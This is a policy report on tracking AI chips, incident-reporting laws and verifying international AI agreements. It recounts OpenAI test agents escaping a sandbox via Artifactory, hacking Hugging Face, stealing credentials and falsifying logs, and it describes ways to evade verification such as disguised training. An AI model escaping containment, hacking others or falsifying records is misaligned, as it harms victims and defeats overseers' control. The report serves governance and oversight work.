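10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

This site would have a tenth of the capacity that satellites can reliably detect. If the compute needed for a given ability also fell by a factor of three each year, in a little over two years, 100 chips in a shipping container could train an equally capable model in the same time.

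Governments can make the search easier by starting a registry early, because each year without one adds to the stock of untracked chips. If they tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips made before tracking began.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Regulators depend on incident reports to learn what a model did, because compute records don't show this. The main laws differ on what developers must report and how quickly.

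California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports.

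New York's deadline for reporting an incident will be 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with California and the EU's Code of Practice, where the deadline depends on how serious the incident is. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code, this means within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

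California keeps the reports confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it may also keep other developers from learning about a danger they share. In August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

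The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these rules, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both later published detailed accounts. The agents got out of OpenAI's isolated test environment through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

- 27 June: A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced this to a hacking test but decided they did not need to stop it.
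- 5 July: After a second alert, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the program offline, made some fixes and told its maker about the flaw the next day. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- 8 July: Agents began reaching the public internet through other flaws in Artifactory.
- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion.
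- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know who was responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- 20 July: While investigating a new alert from the previous day, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.
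- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

For four days, the victim knew it had been attacked but not by whom, while OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, was asking about its own data. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, summarises a news report that the FBI also heard about the attack before OpenAI realised it was involved.

AI laws required little of this information to be shared. Hugging Face went to law enforcement as the victim of a crime, and OpenAI told Artifactory's maker about the flaws, as is customary in the security industry. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law did not require a report of the break-in because its narrow definition of an incident excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities anyway.

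The EU was the only place where a duty to report may have applied. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers models under test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If that reading is right, a company's duty to report can begin before it knows that its model has escaped.

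Shorter deadlines alone would have made little difference. The table applies each rule to two dates when OpenAI could be said to have discovered an incident, ignoring whether the rule was in force or covered the incident.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due if discovery was on 5 July | Report due if discovery was on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 10 July | 25 July |
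| California | 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |

If the reporting period started on 20 July, every deadline fell after OpenAI had told the public. If it had started on 5 July, New York or the EU would have received a report before the break-in began, but a regulator would have had at most three days to act on it. Whether the law requires companies to report an event like the one on 5 July, when agents had taken over a company's own software but had not yet harmed anyone else, therefore matters more than the length of the deadline. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

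OpenAI has since asked California to extend its law to models in training and testing. But it wants the law to cover serious incidents that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That wording might not cover the takeover on 5 July or what agents did inside OpenAI later that month, when they could read 956 stored secrets such as security credentials (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). A duty to report near misses would cover both. In November a report for California's governor recommended broader incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

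A wider reporting duty would mean more paperwork and more false alarms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, treats how to sort incident information as one of the state's important early choices. The number of incidents so far looks manageable for a small team. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

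### When an incident crosses a border

The same complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the US federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign regulators. To learn of such a case, Australia would have to rely on OpenAI, which says it notified the organisations affected, or on the US federal government.

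Even a regulator with a clear legal role may not publish enough for outsiders to judge whether a company reported an incident on time. In a German case, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a website for German software developers, between 11 May and 2 July, and used it as a message board. Four researchers published these findings in early September. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

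Sharing a warning takes little effort and can have a large benefit. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three attacks by Claude. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* suggests that the OpenAI incident prompted the review. Developers in countries that received no such warning would have had less reason to check their own test runs.

### National collection, international summaries

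A workable arrangement would have national regulators collect the information, since they can compel companies to answer and punish them for lying. Each regulator would send agreed summaries to an international body and keep the confidential data in its own country. The body would need two reporting channels with different deadlines.

The first would carry compute figures, perhaps every three months. A country would report its large data centres, the number of advanced chips in them and the number of customers above each warning level. It would not share customers' names, contracts or code. The body could compare the totals with chip makers' sales and satellite images, and ask the country about any large difference.

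The second would carry incident reports, with a first notice within about three days. The notice would state what kind of system was involved, what it did, which countries it might have affected and whether the developer had contained it. Passwords, victims' names and model weights would stay with the national regulator. The regulator could report near misses in a monthly batch unless it thought one was urgent. Some governments would have to change their laws first. California, for example, would need either a new power to send reports abroad or an agreement that the US federal government would forward them.

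Summaries would lose some of the most useful information. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations because they could compare specific passwords, a server name and an online account. A notice saying that AI agents had used stolen passwords to enter a technology company could have described many attacks. Regulators could recover some of the lost information by exchanging digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from details such as a stolen access key. If two codes matched, both countries would know they held the same key without either revealing it, and their investigators could then talk directly.

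Compute totals have a similar weakness, because the developer with three providers would appear as a separate customer in each of three countries. Nobody could add up its use unless the summaries included a shared identifier. Companies may object that even a coded identifier reveals how much compute a rival is renting. The body could withhold these identifiers from its members and tell the relevant regulators only when a customer's combined use passed the threshold.

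Totals also omit the order of events. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July were much more worrying together than apart, but a quarterly count would record them as two minor incidents in one country. Regulators would need to link reports about the same model or test, even if they removed the company's name.

Some technical details are dangerous to share early. Other laboratories that used Artifactory had the most to gain from knowing how the agents got out, but anyone who read a full description could have used the flaw before the software's maker fixed it. The first notice might therefore contain only advice to developers to isolate that type of software, with an explanation after the fix, though some developers would probably ignore unexplained advice.

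A summary, like a country's nuclear accounts, also wouldn't show what the government had left out. Satellites might reveal a large site that was omitted, and a foreign victim might report an omitted attack, but a small site or an incident inside a laboratory could stay hidden.

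## Verification: proving compliance to a regulator or a rival state

A government that receives another country's summary of incidents or chip numbers has to decide whether to believe it. Regulators have an easier task with the companies they supervise. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a company, and the Commission can fine the company for false answers. If China suspected an American laboratory of breaking a treaty, it could not fine the laboratory or make its managers testify, and the American government might be helping to hide the breach.

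Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the worst of both sides, including that each government works with all its companies. One side may want to break the rules in secret, and the other may want to use inspections to steal model weights, code and training data, so the laboratory would also have reason to be suspicious. A method that relies on the operator's honesty may satisfy a regulator but be worthless between rivals. The same may be true of a method that reveals too much, because a regulator usually has a legal duty to keep secrets and a rival does not.

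### Three kinds of opponent

How strong the checks must be depends on who might cheat. Ansari distinguishes companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and governments. Companies mostly want to avoid costs or reporting duties, and existing security features on leading chips can, in principle, make cheating more expensive than complying. A well-funded group in a country with weak enforcement might also physically tamper with some of its chips. A government has laboratories that can take a chip apart, but it can't do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari sees a greater danger in states compromising chips during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

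No chip is certain to withstand tampering by a government that owns it, so Ansari sets treaties the more modest aim of making sure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later, as in nuclear safeguards. Late evidence is good enough if a breach takes years to benefit the country responsible, but it is much less useful if a few weeks of forbidden training could give that country a lasting advantage.

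### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims that a state would have to prove about large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for months:

- Its declared models and their outputs came from the work it describes.
- Those models have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable test result.
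- Declared work accounts for all the capacity of its known data centres.
- It has no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips large enough for a violation.

Model evaluations test for the required properties, and finding hidden capacity is a separate problem. Verifying the other two claims requires ways to check what known chips are doing. Baker and colleagues draw on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts to propose six layers of evidence, each of which they think could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

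| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Gives the fullest view of what chips do | States may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could suit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
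| Physical sensors | Instruments measure things like power use, and a separate facility repeats some of the work | Could suit existing chips | Needs computing facilities that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple, and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
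| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | May need no permission | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Several layers of verification are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each have a 50% chance of exposing a breach and fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). The three layers that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and spies) could easily fail together, because a small, loyal team would be hard to expose through any of them. Most of the technical layers also share a weakness, because they require someone to guard the equipment.

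Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on people to need relatively little preparation, but warn that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve several hard problems. They also warn that verification can expose secrets and concentrate power. If a monitoring device can also switch chips off, they suggest that several parties should have to approve any action.

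### Five methods compared

| Method | What it can prove | Secrets it exposes | Readiness | For a regulator | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared sites | How many chips are present, and whether they are running | Size, layout and security of the site | Usable now | Spot checks on companies | Counting chips and confirming a shutdown |
| Re-running declared work | That a result came from the declared model, data and code | All three, unless a sealed facility does the work | Usable for some open models, unproven for frontier training | Checking reported compute, and which model customers receive | Needs a facility both sides trust |
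| Recording a cluster's data traffic | That declared work explains what went in and out | Coded fingerprints, plus samples examined in a sealed facility | Designs and early prototypes | More than most current laws need | Promising if guards can secure the site |
| Secure hardware | Which software ran, and perhaps how much computing it used | Little, unless the security fails | Commercial versions exist, but none strong enough for a treaty | Confidential audits of models | Only if both sides trust the chips |
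| Inspecting whole laboratories | What researchers are doing, and how they use AI | Nearly everything | Uses existing tools | Permanent inspectors at large developers | Possible soon if governments accept the exposure |

### Inspecting declared sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple arrangement that governments could start immediately. Inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Ansari also rates physical inspection as ready, but notes that it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

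An inspector can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, but this matters less if the rule is that chips must be off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the fallback when other methods leave doubt, because a site can cut power to all its chips from a single point and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. A complete halt is therefore easier to verify than a limit that allows some kinds of training. Of the eight treaty proposals they compared, seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only three include re-running declared work.

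Inspectors will rarely have time to visit every site. Suppose an agreement covers 200 declared sites, of which 4 are in breach, and inspectors choose 40 at random:

Chance of missing all four: (160 × 159 × 158 × 157) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 41%

Chance of visiting at least one: 59%

Chance over two independent rounds: 1 − 0.41² ≈ 83%

For a 95% chance in a single round, they would have to visit 105 sites, more than half the total.

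Inspectors can also miss a breach at a site they visit. If they recognise a breach 70% of the time, one round of inspections has only a 45% chance of catching at least one offender, and two rounds have a 70% chance. These figures assume that the sites stay in breach and that nobody can predict the next visit. A government that learned the schedule could stop the forbidden work before inspectors arrived.

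A 45% chance may still be enough. Cankaya borrows a principle from cryptography, that a state which wants to cheat without anyone noticing is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If the chance of detecting a breach is 45%, deterrence requires the loss from getting caught to be more than 2.2 times the gain from cheating. At 70%, the loss must be more than about 1.4 times the gain. Weak inspections can therefore deter cheating if penalties are heavy, but even excellent inspections may not deter anyone if members would respond to a breach with only a formal complaint. Verification must also give the other members enough confidence to keep complying, which can be harder than deterring a cheat.

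### Re-running a sample of declared work

Training a model involves a long series of small adjustments to its weights. A developer that claims to have trained a model in a certain way can save records along the route, and a verifier can repeat parts of the journey. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking researchers' training runs, works as follows:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves the model's state at the start, the weights at the end and a list of the data used.
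2. It publishes a hash of these records, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered them.
3. A random draw then selects the segments to check. Because the draw comes after the hash, the developer can't prepare only the segments that matter.
4. The verifier restores the starting state, repeats the segment and compares the result with the recorded weights.

The two results may differ slightly even if the developer is honest, so the method compares the difference with how far the weights moved during the segment.

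Random sampling works much better on records than on buildings. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would detect the misreporting with 96% confidence. The same number of checks is enough for a million records or a billion, and hiding a large forbidden training run would probably require many false records.

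Anyone repeating the work needs the weights, data and code. A regulator could use its own secure laboratory, but rival states would need a facility that both trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Re-running can also check a model that is already in use. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the verifier repeats a model's answer using the same random seed, the number that determines its random choices. The repeat should produce almost exactly the same text. With only 300 tokens of output, this method could distinguish a model from a compressed version almost perfectly. Anyone can already use a simple form of this test on open models that a company hosts. A regulator with a trusted copy of a model that passed its safety evaluation could use a similar test to check that customers receive that model.

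None of this would reveal work that the developer left out of its records. The verifier also has to show that the declared work used up the available capacity, and the usual proposal is to measure electricity use.

### Measuring the chips' electricity use

AI chips already contain sensors for power, temperature and data flow. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from these sensors to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip. This method could help a regulator dealing with a cooperative company. A rival state would have less reason to trust the readings, because they pass through software that the operator controls.

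An inspector can instead clamp a probe around a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with a single Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, making 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software identified training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They also tried to disguise training in four ways. The software still detected training at least 99% of the time under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% of the time under the fourth, depending on the model. An additional rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

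Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used software that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so the verifier doesn't have to anticipate every disguise. On one H200, the system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the software learns from a recording the verifier makes while the operator runs the chip. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the system raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the omission. But if the operator secretly runs training during the recording, the system can miss hidden training and show no sign of a problem.

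One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if each of 10,000 chips produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,100 an hour. They could limit investigations to cases where many chips raised an alarm together, since large training runs use many chips at once. False alarms would also make real breaches easier to deny. Cankaya points out that a mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that altered a chip's memory, so treaty members should agree in advance how to investigate one.

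Recognising a type of work is easier than measuring how much of it took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates the most hidden computing that a power reading can't rule out, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. In measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16. The share can exceed one because hidden work can use a simpler number format, which lets the chip do more operations per second. A more realistic attempt at concealment could still hide at least 0.41 of declared capacity, so a power meter is a weak check by itself.

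β fell to 0.059 when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied. If that figure applied to a site with 10,000 H100 chips, the site could still hide the work of about 590 of them, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in roughly 200 days. Power readings and re-running are therefore much stronger together, but they would still leave a gap that matters if the treaty's limit were low or the site very large.

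### Recording data that enters and leaves a cluster

Another approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving an AI data centre, since hidden work is of little use if its results can't leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that hashes all of this data. The other state receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data itself. Later, the verifier selects some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a sealed facility, which checks that the declared work explains it.

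The main advantage is that neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The operator uses a passive optical splitter, which copies the light in a fibre, to confirm that only hashes reach the other state. The verifier has its own way to confirm that nobody has altered them. This avoids a long-standing problem in arms control. Cankaya reports in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear researchers spent thirty years trying and failing to build electronic equipment that both sides could trust.

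Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built and tested the complete device, but they estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains that taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication, so guards would still have to make sure that data had no other way out. The largest remaining gap is that an operator might hide information inside a model's ordinary answers. Re-running the model can expose this more reliably if the same input produces exactly the same answer each time, which some recent software makes possible.

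A simpler version limits how much data machines can send each other, without reading it. Machines training a model together constantly exchange updates, but each can answer customers' questions largely alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a working prototype from two machines with two A100 chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes a second sent when answering text questions. They suggest a limit of 1 megabyte a second for this setup. Image generation came close to the limit, peaking at 0.7 megabytes a second, and loading a model at the start exceeded it, so operators would need an exception for loading.

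Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested a training method designed to communicate less. It reduced the data sent between the machines from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte a second:

Ordinary training: 10¹³ ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Low-communication training: 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours

The limit held up against basic attempts to get around it, but the comparison suggests that better training methods could make it much less effective. The prototype relied on software installed by the operator, which would suit a regulator better than a rival state. Companies have built physical prototypes of network taps and limits, which should be harder to deceive.

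### Secure hardware that reports on chip use

Some chips have a protected area called an enclave, which keeps data secret even from the computer's owner. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how an enclave proves what software it is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a report listing the software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates before sending in any data.

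A secure enclave could solve a practical problem for regulators. A developer doesn't want to give its model's weights to a tester, and a tester with questions about biological weapons doesn't want to show those questions to the developer. Both could put their material into the enclave and receive only the result. They would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the guarantee fails if the chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its keys. An American regulator might accept that from an American chip company. China would have good reason not to, because the US government, which it would be checking, could pressure the company.

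Scale is another obstacle. When Ansari reviewed the technology in April 2026, the protected mode on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, whereas frontier training uses thousands. Ansari also notes that manufacturers designed these features to keep cloud customers' data apart, not to withstand physical attacks by a chip's owner.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that records the chip's work and signs claims about it. A claim could be that a developer used a certain amount of computing, trained on certain data, or did not perform a forbidden operation. Trying to open the case would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

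A treaty might not need such drastic measures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a case that only shows signs of tampering could be enough if inspectors can examine the chips and nobody has to prevent misuse immediately. A country would probably also accept such a case more readily than a chip that foreigners could cause to fail. The case would reduce inspectors' work but not replace them.

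### Inspecting whole laboratories

All these methods check chips and data, but some proposed rules restrict research. For example, the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would forbid certain work on more efficient training. Power readings don't show whether an AI agent is fixing a website or designing its successor.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the US and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computing use, but they could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records, and AI agents could help inspectors search them.

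With this access, inspectors could enforce detailed limits. They could find out which jobs use the most computing power and whether those jobs are research into more capable AI. They could also check how long agents work without supervision, or which skills a company is trying to improve in its models. A regulator could use the same approach at home, much as inspectors already question staff at banks and nuclear power plants. The White House accord already provides for outside experts in leading American companies, though they don't answer to a regulator.

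A company's records are less reliable if someone can alter them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a way to falsify their logs. Inspectors could also misjudge early alerts, as OpenAI's own staff did. Inspectors would need independent measurements, such as power readings, to compare with the logs. They would also need access to military laboratories, since otherwise a government could move the forbidden research there.

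### Does a treaty have to wait for better technology?

Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, rating how ready each one was and how well it suited different kinds of agreement. Many that suit domestic law are deployable or nearly so, including billing records, customer checks, software that recognises AI training, and licences based on reported compute. Six would form the core of treaty verification:

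| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Meters inside chips that count operations | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
| A guarantee processor beside each chip | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Controls on the chip supply chain | Usable now or soon |

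Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published evidence, and secret work by governments or chip makers may be further along. Public research has also advanced since April. For example, Kimpson measured a false-alarm rate for detecting training from a chip's electricity use, although only on a single chip.

Choussat and Khoja conclude the opposite, that governments could verify a slowdown without new technology. Scher and Thiergart take a similar but more cautious view. They accept that most of the methods they studied need years of work, but argue that physical access can often replace them. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ansari's list also includes physical inspection. Much of the missing technology would let a state prove what its chips are doing without showing its rival the models,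 data and code. Governments could start verification sooner if they were willing to reveal more of this information.

Lawfare argues that competition limits what states and companies will reveal, and sees a solution in techniques that run an agreed check on private data and disclose only the result. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already easy to steal, since employees change jobs, spies bribe staff, and hackers break in. That is partly convincing, but a leak usually gives a rival only part of the picture, perhaps months late, while an inspector with access to a company's code could see everything the company learned that day.

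Nuclear arms control is an imperfect precedent for inspecting whole AI laboratories, because reading a laboratory's code and experiment logs could teach a rival how to build its model. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's military bases, but counting a warhead doesn't teach anyone how to build it. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which compares 99 arms-control mechanisms from 1959 to 2015, found that inspectors from international institutions tended to get access to wider areas, whereas states that inspected each other looked more closely at particular items. Inspecting a whole laboratory would require rivals to allow both wide access and close examination, which would be unusual.

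The country in the lead would also give up more, so it might refuse if its lead were long or if it thought the danger was exaggerated. Some political support exists already. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Supporting this work, however, is a much smaller commitment than letting Chinese inspectors read a company's messages.

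Governments that refuse to open their laboratories could still let inspectors count chips, install cameras and limit the data passing between machines. These measures would reveal far less than laboratory access and could support a ban on large training runs, at least until training methods needed much less communication. Inspectors would not be able to tell from them whether a company was using its existing models to design better ones.

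## What to do first, and with which countries

Governments could begin counting chips and installing cameras soon, but few want to go first. A government can regulate its own developers and then look for partners, wait until other countries accept the same limits, or pass laws that become stricter as others join. It also has to choose which countries to negotiate with, and several overlapping sets of talks were under way by December 2026.

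### National law, an agreement, or both at once

One argument for starting with national law is speed. In September 2026 a group of world leaders called on governments to consider an international institution for AI. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement takes years to negotiate, while companies carry on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said the EU and the United States could act immediately by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking. He argued that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

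A government with a working regulator can also make more credible promises to other countries. Britain lacks this advantage. The Labour Party's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not introduced a bill more than a year after taking office. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international compact with independent checks that British law does not require. The announcement from 10 Downing Street included a cyber security bill but no law on frontier developers.

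National rules can also create support for an agreement, because companies that have to follow a rule at home have a reason to want their foreign rivals to follow it. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and by 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, supported international limits.

People who favor negotiating first can reply that this works only for rules that barely weaken a country's competitive position. A country can require incident reports without falling behind, but a long pause in training would give its rivals time to catch up, and the country could no longer offer its own pause in exchange for a similar one elsewhere. The two leading powers seem to think this way. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits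 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) recounts that China's foreign ministry dismissed an American executive's call to slow down as "fearmongering".

The right order therefore depends on how heavy a burden a rule imposes. Reporting duties, outside testing and whistleblower protection are worth having at home whatever other countries do, so a government has little reason to delay them. For more burdensome limits, it may do better to legislate and negotiate at the same time. The LabourList article proposes this for Britain, with a law that makes the pursuit of superintelligence illegal while British diplomats lead talks on an international ban. But Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, might then move the forbidden work to its parent company's offices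 in the United States. Britain could avoid this by passing the ban but delaying its effect until the United States had one too.

### Writing a trigger clause

A trigger clause brings a stricter national duty into force once other countries have adopted the same duty. The EU made this kind of offer on climate change in 2007, when it promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" cuts. Governments could argue about what was comparable, and the EU never adopted the higher target.

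An AI law would need a more exact condition. An illustrative version might read:

1. Developers must report serious incidents and submit frontier models to outside tests from the day this law takes effect.
2. Ninety days after the condition in paragraph 3 is met, no developer may start or continue a training run above a stated amount of compute.
3. The condition is that the United States, China and three other named countries have an equivalent limit in force. A limit is equivalent if it covers internal and military projects, a regulator can stop a training run, and foreign inspectors have visited every large data centre.
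4. An independent panel must decide within 60 days whether the condition is met. If it misses the deadline, the condition counts as met.
5. If a named country repeals its limit or stops enforcing it, it has six months to restore it. After that, paragraph 2 no longer applies.

The number of countries in the condition affects who will join. Take the earlier example of five countries, in which a safeguard costs the country that adopts it 10 and brings each of the five a benefit of 8. A country that expects the other four to pass the law faces these results:

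If the clause requires all five: 30 for joining, 0 for staying out

If any four are enough: 30 for joining, 32 for staying out

A clause that keeps a treaty from taking effect until every country has joined removes the temptation to let others do the work. It also helps with risks that can be reduced only if every country acts, because no country has to carry out a safeguard until all the others have adopted it. But it gives every country a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and has never taken effect.

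A lower requirement can still leave one country with a veto. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions, so after the United States refused to join, it could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A similar requirement based on AI chips would probably give the United States a veto at almost any threshold, because it hosts so much of the world's AI computing power.

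Governments could also game the condition. The easiest way would be to pass the required law and not enforce it, which is why the illustrative clause requires completed inspections. A government could also set its compute limit just above its own companies' largest planned training run, or exempt research. A government that regretted its promise could insist that foreign laws were not equivalent, so a panel should decide that question by a deadline. Developers might hurry to start large runs before the limit applied, so the clause also covers runs in progress.

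Some triggers would depend on what models can do instead of what other countries have done. The September statement calls for an institution that could bring governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed", but it doesn't set any thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. A developer could also avoid a capability trigger by making its model look weak or delaying the test. Leicht and Singer describe a similar problem with the companies' own calls to slow down. The industry has not agreed whether to measure its pace by capabilities, computing power, or how companies divide their resources between running current models and building new ones. A law could use several measures and let any one of them trigger a meeting. Some false alarms would be acceptable because a meeting is a mild consequence.

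A trigger clause reduces the fear of acting alone, but the countries that rely on it still need verification.

### The United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described a planned "protocol", intended partly to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

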